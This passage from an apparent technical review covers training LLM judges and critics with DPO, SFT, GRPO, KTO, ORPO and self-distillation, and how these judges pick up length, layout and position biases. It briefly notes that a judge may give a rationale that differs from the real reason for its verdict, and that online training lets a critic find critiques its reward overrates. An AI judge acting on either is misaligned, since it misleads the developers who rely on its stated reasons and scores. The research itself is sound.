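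The team trained three judges on each mixture: Con-J, a version of Con-J that gave verdicts without rationales, and a standard reward model. They tested the judges on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the bias reversed, where the wrong answer was the conversational or padded one. A judge that had learned to favour such answers would do badly on these reversed pairs.

Con-J outperformed the reward model after training on biased data. On the reversed pairs, it also did significantly better than the version without rationales once γ exceeded 0.2 for format bias and 0.33 for verbosity bias. On unaltered pairs, the two versions performed about equally well.

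These are fairly weak cues. If the unaltered pairs lean neither way, γ = 0.2 means that format agrees with the label in 60% of pairs, and using it lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. At γ = 0.33, length agrees with the label in about two-thirds of pairs, and using it lowers the loss to 0.638. None of this difference showed up in the ordinary test, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would have seen no advantage in writing rationales.

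Ye and colleagues argue that having to produce rationales as well as verdicts makes a judge less free to base everything on the cue, because the bias affects the verdict labels more directly than the text of the rationales. They attribute the reward model's weakness to its output layer, which starts from random values and has to learn what a good answer is from the biased data. Con-J instead keeps the language model's original way of producing text.

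The gap between the two versions of Con-J may have another cause. The verdict gets little of the training signal when it follows a long rationale, so the cue may have had less influence on it. This can't fully explain the gap at γ = 1, because every judge was over 99% accurate on its biased training data, but it might matter more at lower values of γ.

The experiment is good evidence that written reasons can make verdicts less sensitive to style, but the protection is partial, and the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, artificial biases and maths problems with known answers. Ye and colleagues measured only verdicts here, not whether the rationales mentioned the true error or the padding. Con-J's rationales became less consistent with its verdicts during ordinary training, so a judge could still choose an answer for its style and give a different reason.

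The result also suggests a possible drawback of the verdict-only pairs in SFR-Judge's training data. They strengthen the signal for the verdict but omit the reasons, which seemed to protect Con-J.

### Do trained judges prefer answers that look better?

The LLMBar benchmark includes adversarial pairs, each with one answer that follows the instructions and another that looks better but doesn't. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on LLMBar's four adversarial sets. The accuracy of these judges ranged from 16.5% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

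Those judges are now old, and their developers trained them to imitate example judgments instead of using DPO. The result still shows that a strong preference for style can arise without DPO. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to write fluent, wordy text also come to prefer it. That can't be the only cause, because a classifier they built on DeBERTa, which does not generate text, also scored below 50% on three of the four sets.

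Later judges have the same problem. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on adversarial LLMBar pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Average accuracy was 45.6%, and 72% of the judges scored below 50%, although their median accuracy on the easy pairs was 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, so a judge that had learned from ordinary data to prefer longer answers would be wrong on most of them.

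JudgeBiasBench covers more kinds of style. To build it, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) took pairs of answers that people had compared and introduced one of 12 biases into each pair. For style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed a feature, such as attractive layout, from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table gives the percentage of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, so lower is better.

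| Judge | Length | Layout | Confident tone | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 23.9 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 31.5 | 31.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 | 45.5 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
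| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 |

Selene-1-Mini is the most relevant judge because its developers trained it with DPO and an SFT term. It is less susceptible to bias overall than the three judges trained by imitation, but layout and a confident tone still overturn nearly half of its correct verdicts.

Selene's overall rate is lower than the 31.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model of the same family and size, but introducing the biases reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount. Selene's fell by 14.4 points, from 75.2% to 60.8%, and Llama's by 14.3, from 71.2% to 56.9%. Selene changes fewer verdicts from right to wrong, which lowers its rate, but it also changes fewer from wrong to right, which the rate ignores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by only about two points.

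Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, finds an even stronger preference for layout in five prompted general models. Each test pair presented the same content once in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and once in plain prose. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four models with the higher scores chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Formatting may make an answer slightly easier to read, but those four models overvalue it.

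The judges differed more in their preferences for length. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five usually chose the complete answer over one cut short, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. A judge's response to length therefore depends partly on whether the extra words add anything.

Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, whereas position badly affected several judges in JudgeBiasBench. The two tests measured different things. Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and allowed ties, so position mattered only if the judge saw a difference that wasn't there. Zhou and colleagues swapped the order of two answers of different quality.

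Wang and colleagues report a more encouraging result for SFR-Judge, which scored 85.0% on EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 hand-written pairs covering six biases. But SFR-Judge's training data included OffsetBias, a related dataset of wrong answers with attractive features, so the benchmark partly tests familiar material. With 80 pairs, the score also has a margin of error of about eight points either way. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on data that included OffsetBias, the share of its correct verdicts that biases overturned on JudgeBiasBench fell from 26.9% to 20.5%. That is a moderate improvement, but the remaining errors show that training on such data doesn't guarantee resistance to other biases.

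### Length and position inside the judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for these biases in the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. They changed the activations of 41 judges and recorded the effect on the verdicts.

Some of the position bias passes through a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Switching off the most responsible heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks by 51%.

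Length has its own direction in the judges' activations. Removing that direction changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but the judges' agreement with people didn't improve. Correcting the bias doesn't by itself help a judge work out which answer is right, so developers who report only a fall in bias may have made the judge fairer without making it more accurate.

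The judges' activations often contain relevant information that their verdicts don't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict people's preferences from the activations. It reached 84.6% accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the judges' own verdicts averaged 45.6%. Much of the probe's accuracy came from response length, but a probe trained after they removed the influence of nine surface features still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels.

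They then used DPO to show how biased labels affect a model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% against human labels when it was trained on pairs labelled with one judge's verdicts. With labels from the probe it scored 78.7%, close to the 82.5% it reached with human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, but the differences are large. In this case DPO failed because of the labels, and better labels fixed most of the problem without any change to the loss.

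### Matching and balancing the pairs

The simplest remedy is to choose pairs in which style doesn't predict the label. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) drop any pair whose texts differ in length by more than 100 words before running DPO. Their pairs contain answers to open-ended questions, not critiques. Their main results compare the whole method with other kinds of training, so they don't show what the length filter contributed.

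A limit of 100 words would have little effect on short critiques. The comments in RbtAct's pairs average about 65 tokens, so nearly all would pass. A limit on the difference in length also doesn't remove length as a shortcut. If every preferred critique is exactly 20 words longer than the rejected one, all the pairs pass the filter and length still predicts every label.

Balancing the pairs so that the preferred critique is longer as often as it is shorter works better in principle. If the preferred critique is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200, a developer could keep 200 of each, and the critic could then no longer reduce the loss just by favouring longer critiques. That discards 60% of the data. Giving the 200 pairs four times the weight keeps all the data, but any wrong labels among them then count four times as much. If the critic has written several critiques of each answer, the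 developer can instead look for more pairs in which the better critique is shorter.

A developer can check whether a dataset needs this by training a classifier on length alone and measuring how often it predicts the label. Mukherjee and Sitaram do this for benchmarks, and their classifier's accuracy is 80% on adversarial LLMBar and 96% on RewardBench 2, but only 52% on JudgeBench. The same check works on training pairs, and with other features such as the number of headings or confident words.

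The evidence is stronger for using pairs that differ only in substance. IF-CRITIC's matched pairs keep most differences in layout and tone out of the DPO margin, and training on them produced a clearly better judge than training on ordinary pairs. This result supports the method but does not prove that the critic ignored style, because the experiment measured verdicts and the replacement segment can still differ in style from the original.

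### Swapping the answers

For a judge that chooses between two answers, developers can include each training pair in both orders, with the verdict changed to match, so that position predicts the right verdict only half the time. The judge can still learn to rely on length or layout, because swapping the order doesn't change either answer's length or layout.

Swapping the order of a pair also helps when the judge is in use. Soumik had each model judge a pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, though the gain was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Combining swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring rubric raised agreement significantly, by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, but these results don't show how much swapping contributed.

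Removing one bias can expose another. Averaging over both presentation orders raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% across Mukherjee and Sitaram's eight benchmarks. But it lowered accuracy on adversarial LLMBar from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had been hiding part of the length bias.

### Penalising length in the loss

Length-regularised DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps all the pairs and changes the loss. The idea is to subtract a cost of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The ideal model then has an implicit reward of β times its log-ratio plus α times the length of the critique, up to a constant, and the loss becomes

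$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|c^+| - |c^-|)\big)$$

The extra term accounts for the part of the preference that length can explain, so the critic has less left to learn. Suppose the critiques in every pair differ by 40 tokens and the preferred one is longer in 80% of pairs. With α = 0.035, the extra term is about 1.39 when the preferred critique is longer and −1.39 when it is shorter. Pairs that favour the longer critique start with a weight of 0.2β and the others with 0.8β. The push towards longer critiques (0.8 × 0.2β = 0.16β) therefore cancels the push towards shorter ones (0.2 × 0.8β = 0.16β). The average loss now starts at 0.500, which is also the lowest loss the critic could reach using length alone.

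The penalty applies equally to useful detail and padding. A critique that describes two real errors needs more words than one that describes only the first, so a large α would make the critic leave out the second. The penalty also doesn't correct for tone or layout. For a judge, the formula uses the lengths of the critiques, so it doesn't address a preference for long answers. To test the penalty on a critic, a developer would need to count the errors the critic finds at several values of α.

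### Training on attractive wrong answers

Developers can also make a judge more resistant to style by training it on wrong answers that look good. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers containing subtle errors and a chosen feature, such as invented authorities or a confident tone. They added these answers to ordinary pairs, briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Accuracy is in per cent, and the bias rate is the same measure as before.

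| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Without the attractive wrong answers | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| With them | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

This is the largest reduction in bias of any training method discussed here. Accuracy was slightly lower elsewhere, with 49.7% agreement on JudgeBench, compared with 53.4% after training on ordinary pairs.

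However, the trained judge is 5.3 points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the originals, which is suspicious because resistance to style should at most make the two accuracies equal. In both the new training data and the biased test pairs, the wrong answer nearly always has the attractive style. The judge may still be relying on style, but now counting it against an answer. That would raise its score on JudgeBiasBench, but might also make it underrate correct answers that are well organised.

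To rule this out, a test needs pairs in which the attractive answer is right, and the training data should contain as many of these as pairs in which the attractive answer is wrong. Developers could then use the same data for DPO by sampling judgments and sorting them by whether the verdict is correct. Zhou and colleagues trained their generative judges with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much of the reduction DPO would achieve.

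## How DPO compares with imitation and online reinforcement learning

The two main alternatives to DPO for training critics are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and online reinforcement learning. SFT trains the critic to imitate good critiques and makes no use of bad ones. In online reinforcement learning, the critic writes new critiques throughout training, and each one receives a reward.

### Copying only the right judgments

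The clearest test of SFT uses Con-J, the judge trained on its own right and wrong judgments. Ye and colleagues trained a version of it with SFT on the right judgments alone. The figures are percentages of correct choices between two answers.

| | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO with a tiny SFT term | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

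Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gained 0.8 to 1.8 points, while DPO gained 8.4 to 21.6. Both started from the same model and drew on the same set of judgments, but only DPO trained on the incorrect ones.

Ye and colleagues explain the gap by the wording that opposite verdicts share, which a model can imitate without reading the answers.

The SFT loss falls only slightly when a judge learns to be right every time. Suppose the judge is right 63.4% of the time on some input. If it wrote only its right judgments, in the same proportions as before, the probability of each would be divided by 0.634, which would lower the SFT loss by −log 0.634, or 0.46. If a judgment has 80 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, the loss starts at 80, so this is a reduction of about 0.6%. Making every token 1% more likely would lower the loss by 0.80, and the judge can do that by memorising phrases. The DPO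 loss, by contrast, falls only when right judgments become more likely relative to wrong ones.

Even so, the Self-Taught Evaluator improved considerably through SFT on its own correct judgments, though it was ten times the size of Con-J and trained on different data. Ye and colleagues also report only one learning rate for Con-J, and SFT may have needed a different one. Their result is good evidence that DPO made better use of Con-J's data than SFT did, but it doesn't show that SFT always fails.

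### Copying a stronger judge

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the 8B version of SFR-Judge, which was trained on critiques from a 70B teacher. Results for choices and classifications are percentages, and results for ratings are correlations with reference ratings.

| | Choices | Classifications | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
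| DPO and SFT | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Even with a better teacher, SFT produced only 1.9 of the full method's 9.6-point gain on choices. On ratings, however, it produced 0.11 of the total gain of 0.13. One possible reason is that a judge has to learn how a rating scale is normally used, such as how bad an answer must be to get a 2, and examples can teach that directly.

Most of DPO's advantage over imitation (SFT) on choices came from training the verdict separately, on verdict-only pairs. With only full-critique pairs, the combination of DPO and SFT was just 3.1 points above SFT alone.

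Neither experiment tests DPO by itself, because both full methods include an SFT term. *Atla Selene Mini* describes trying weights of 0.5 and 1 on the SFT term, but it reports no run with the DPO or SFT loss alone.

### How online training works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method of online reinforcement learning for judges. For each input, the judge writes a group of judgments, and each gets a reward *r*. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

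$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

*r̄* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. *A* is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens of a judgment more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a judge compares the two answers to the soldiers' problem 16 times, picking 475 metres, the correct answer, 12 times and 700 metres four times. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The judge then generates new judgments for the next update.

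With DPO, developers usually write and label the pairs once and can reuse them for any number of training runs, but the pairs only cover old mistakes. Suppose they teach the critic to check the subtraction instead of praising the layout, but the critic then starts to work out 350 × 3 as 1,150. If no dispreferred critique contains that error, DPO has no example to train against. Under GRPO, the critic would make the error during training and get a low reward if it led to a wrong verdict. Developers can get part of this benefit with DPO by training in rounds and collecting new pairs before each one.

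Online training takes more compute because the model has to generate text during training. Qin and colleagues trained the JURIST code judges with DPO on one GPU but needed two for GRPO, one to generate judgments and the other to update the model.

Computing the reward adds to the work of online training. Checking a verdict against a known label takes almost no compute, but measuring effects on revisions, as RCO does, would take 80 revisions and 160 comparisons for a group of 16 critiques. This work would have to be repeated whenever training returned to the same input. Online training also gives the critic repeated chances to find critiques that the reward scores too highly.

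### Which inputs each method learns from

Qin and colleagues work out how strongly each method trains on an input. For GRPO with large groups and two possible rewards, the strength is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the judge's current chance of being right on that input. It is 0.5 when the judge is right half the time, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. GRPO therefore concentrates on inputs where the judge is inconsistent. In DPO, by contrast, every pair starts with the same weight however well the judge already does on that input.

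In practice, easy inputs also drop out of DPO training, because samples that all reach the same verdict yield no pair. Qin and colleagues found that an untrained 8B judge's eight verdicts were all right or all wrong on 70% of the easy programming problems in their training data, compared with 38% for a 1.7B judge. As judges improve, both methods therefore have fewer useful inputs unless developers find harder ones.

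### KTO and ORPO

Two relatives of DPO also train on fixed data. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad on each critique, so it doesn't require pairs. If *ρ* is a critique's log-ratio, the losses for a good and a bad critique are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - \rho)\big)$$

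apart from constants that balance the two classes. The reference point *z* stays fixed during each update. KTO can in principle learn from inputs where all the samples are right or all are wrong, which Con-J could use only with the help of hints.

KTO also treats wrong labels differently. Suppose a label conflicts strongly with the critic's current preferences, so that the expression inside σ is −3. Under DPO, a pair with β*m* = −3 has 1.9 times its starting weight. Under KTO, the critique has only 18% of the weight it would have at zero. This lower weight reduces the harm from mislabelled critiques, but it also limits how much KTO corrects the critic's confident mistakes.

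Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) has no reference model. It combines imitation of the preferred critique with a comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar{P}(c^+) - \mu\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar{P}(c^+)}{1-\bar{P}(c^+)} - \log\frac{\bar{P}(c^-)}{1-\bar{P}(c^-)}\right)$$

*P̄* is the geometric mean of a critique's token probabilities, so the critique's length doesn't directly change it. Qin and colleagues set μ, the weight on the comparison, to 0.1, so their version is mostly imitation.

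### Four training methods on code

Qin and colleagues tested all of these methods on judges that choose between programs. In training, a judgment counted as right if it picked a program that passed the unit tests. They trained on problems released before August 2024 and tested on 131 problems released from February 2025 onwards. For each test problem, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote four programs. The judge compared all six pairs, and the program that won the most comparisons became the final choice.

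The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen program passed, before Qin and colleagues applied the learned weights, the paper's main subject.

| Training | Base model | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 81.7 | 65.6 |
| KTO | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 83.2 | 67.2 |
| ORPO | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 81.7 | 65.6 |
| GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 69.0 |
| Random choice | – | 76.0 | 54.9 |
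| Perfect choice | – | 87.0 | 75.4 |

The first three rows are a fair comparison because they share a base model and a data source, but their scores differ very little. All four programs passed on 83 of the problems and none passed on 17, so a judge could affect the result on only the other 31. DPO and ORPO each got 24 of those right, and KTO got 26. Each score comes from a single run. When Qin and colleagues ran the same GRPO judge ten times with different random seeds, its score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, or 1.7 problems.

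The evidence for KTO is slightly stronger than those two problems suggest. Qin and colleagues also trained each judge with three kinds of learned weights, and KTO matched or beat DPO every time, both overall and on hard problems. But all the comparisons use the same 31 problems, so KTO's lead is only enough to justify trying it.

The GRPO judge did slightly better with about an eighth of the parameters. It also started from a newer model and went through SFT first, so we can't tell how much of this efficiency came from GRPO and how much from the starting point.

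### What GRPO added after imitation

The same study compares SFT with GRPO on one base model. These scores are averages over five runs of the test.

| Qwen3-1.7B | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9 | 62.0 |
| After SFT | 82.4 | 67.2 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 83.2 | 68.5 |
| After SFT and GRPO with learned weights | 84.4 | 71.5 |

Imitation through SFT accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points gained before the weights were added, whereas in Con-J it accounted for almost none of the gain. GRPO added only 0.8 points, or about one problem. Because GRPO ran after SFT, it had less room to improve the judge, and this experiment can't show how well it would have done without SFT.

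GRPO also showed no clear advantage in another pair of runs. Qin and colleagues had a small set of newer, harder problems with programs written by stronger models. GRPO on that set alone and SFT on the 442 comparisons built from those models' programs both reached 82.1%. The two sets of training data are closely related but may not be identical. On hard problems, GRPO was ahead by 0.8 points, or half a problem. More experience with a small dataset doesn't seem to have been enough to make online training worthwhile.

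### Signs of progress during training

*Think-J* (2025) compares training curves for an offline method based on DPO and three online methods, GRPO, PPO and Reinforce++. All runs used HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of people's choices between answers. The paper calls GRPO the most robust of the four because reward rose steadily and the model's judgments gradually became longer, while their length fluctuated under the other methods.

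These are useful signs of stable training, but a judge can get more reward on its training data without becoming more accurate on new data. Longer judgments aren't necessarily better either. Qin and colleagues' judge became more accurate with training, while its average judgment shrank from 5,700 tokens to 1,200. *Think-J* also credits GRPO with a low value-function loss, which is puzzling because standard GRPO has no value function (a separate model that predicts rewards) and uses the group's average reward instead.

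### When the reward sees only the verdict

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that reinforcement learning from verdicts is now the dominant way to train judges, but they argue that it wastes information. People who choose between two answers often also write down their reasons. A reward for the right verdict doesn't use those reasons, and it gives every token in a judgment the same credit, so "the" gets as much credit as a token that names the decisive error.

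They expect this to matter most when the right criterion is unclear. In the soldiers' problem, correctness obviously comes first, and the judge only has to check the arithmetic carefully. If the question asks for a short story, the judge has to decide whether originality, style or following the instructions matters most, and if it picks the wrong criterion, it can choose the wrong story even when it applies that criterion perfectly.

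Their alternative is self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student reads the question and the two answers and writes a judgment. The teacher is the same model, but it also reads a person's reason for the choice, *f*. At each token of the student's judgment, training moves the student's predictions for the next token towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, c_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x, f, c_{<t})\big)$$

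*T* is the number of tokens in the judgment, *c*₍<*t*₎ is the text before token *t*, and each update holds the teacher fixed. In one of the paper's examples, a person wrote that the better answer "correctly includes" something. At the point where the judgment names a criterion, the student spread its probability across several criteria, while the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 97%.

Much of the training signal falls on such choices. Hong and colleagues examined 102 judgments and found that the words naming and defining criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

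They also found that training on every token wasn't best. At some tokens, the reason makes the teacher's predictions much more certain than the student's, and they suspect that copying these predictions teaches the student to memorise particular phrases. So they tried leaving out the 70% of tokens where the teacher's certainty was highest relative to the student's. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three versions of a 30-billion-parameter judge, including one trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

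| | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

All the judges used the same base model and dataset, but the self-distilled judges also learned from the written reasons. The reasons helped on chat and factuality, while the judge trained on verdicts alone did better on maths and safety in RewardBench 2. These results mostly fit the argument. But the overall gain depended on leaving tokens out, and omitting 30% or 50% of them raised the average only to about 80.7%. Hong and colleagues report these trials on the same two benchmarks, so the score for the best setting may be slightly too high.

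They didn't include a judge trained with DPO, but most of the criticism also applies to pairs labelled by verdict, since the label doesn't mark which words made a judgment better. IF-CRITIC's matched pairs are one remedy, and pairs made using people's written reasons could be another. Con-J's hints already tell the model which answer is better. A developer could add the person's reason to the hint, then prefer the judgment that follows that reason to one that reaches the same verdict for a different reason.

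### Comparisons that rate the critique

These experiments measure almost only how accurately a judge chooses answers, which is little evidence about the reasons it writes. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate Con-J's rationales, but only to compare different amounts of DPO data. Hong and colleagues counted the distinct criteria their judges used and found more variety when they left tokens out. They did not check whether the judges applied those criteria correctly, and they did not include the judge trained with Dr. GRPO in the count.

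Two studies of written feedback compare critiques before and after DPO, starting from a model trained with SFT. In Woodrow et al., course staff found comments on students' work more insightful after DPO. In Wu et al., reviewers found comments on scientific papers more actionable but hardly more helpful. These ratings are better evidence about critiques than any verdict score. However, DPO added preference labels and further training in both studies, which may explain part of the gains. Neither study tried online reinforcement learning.

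Wang and colleagues trained an SFT-only judge from the same base model as SFR-Judge 8B, but they used MetaCritique to check only the full judge's critiques. Running it on the SFT-only judge's critiques as well would show whether DPO improved the critiques or only the verdicts.
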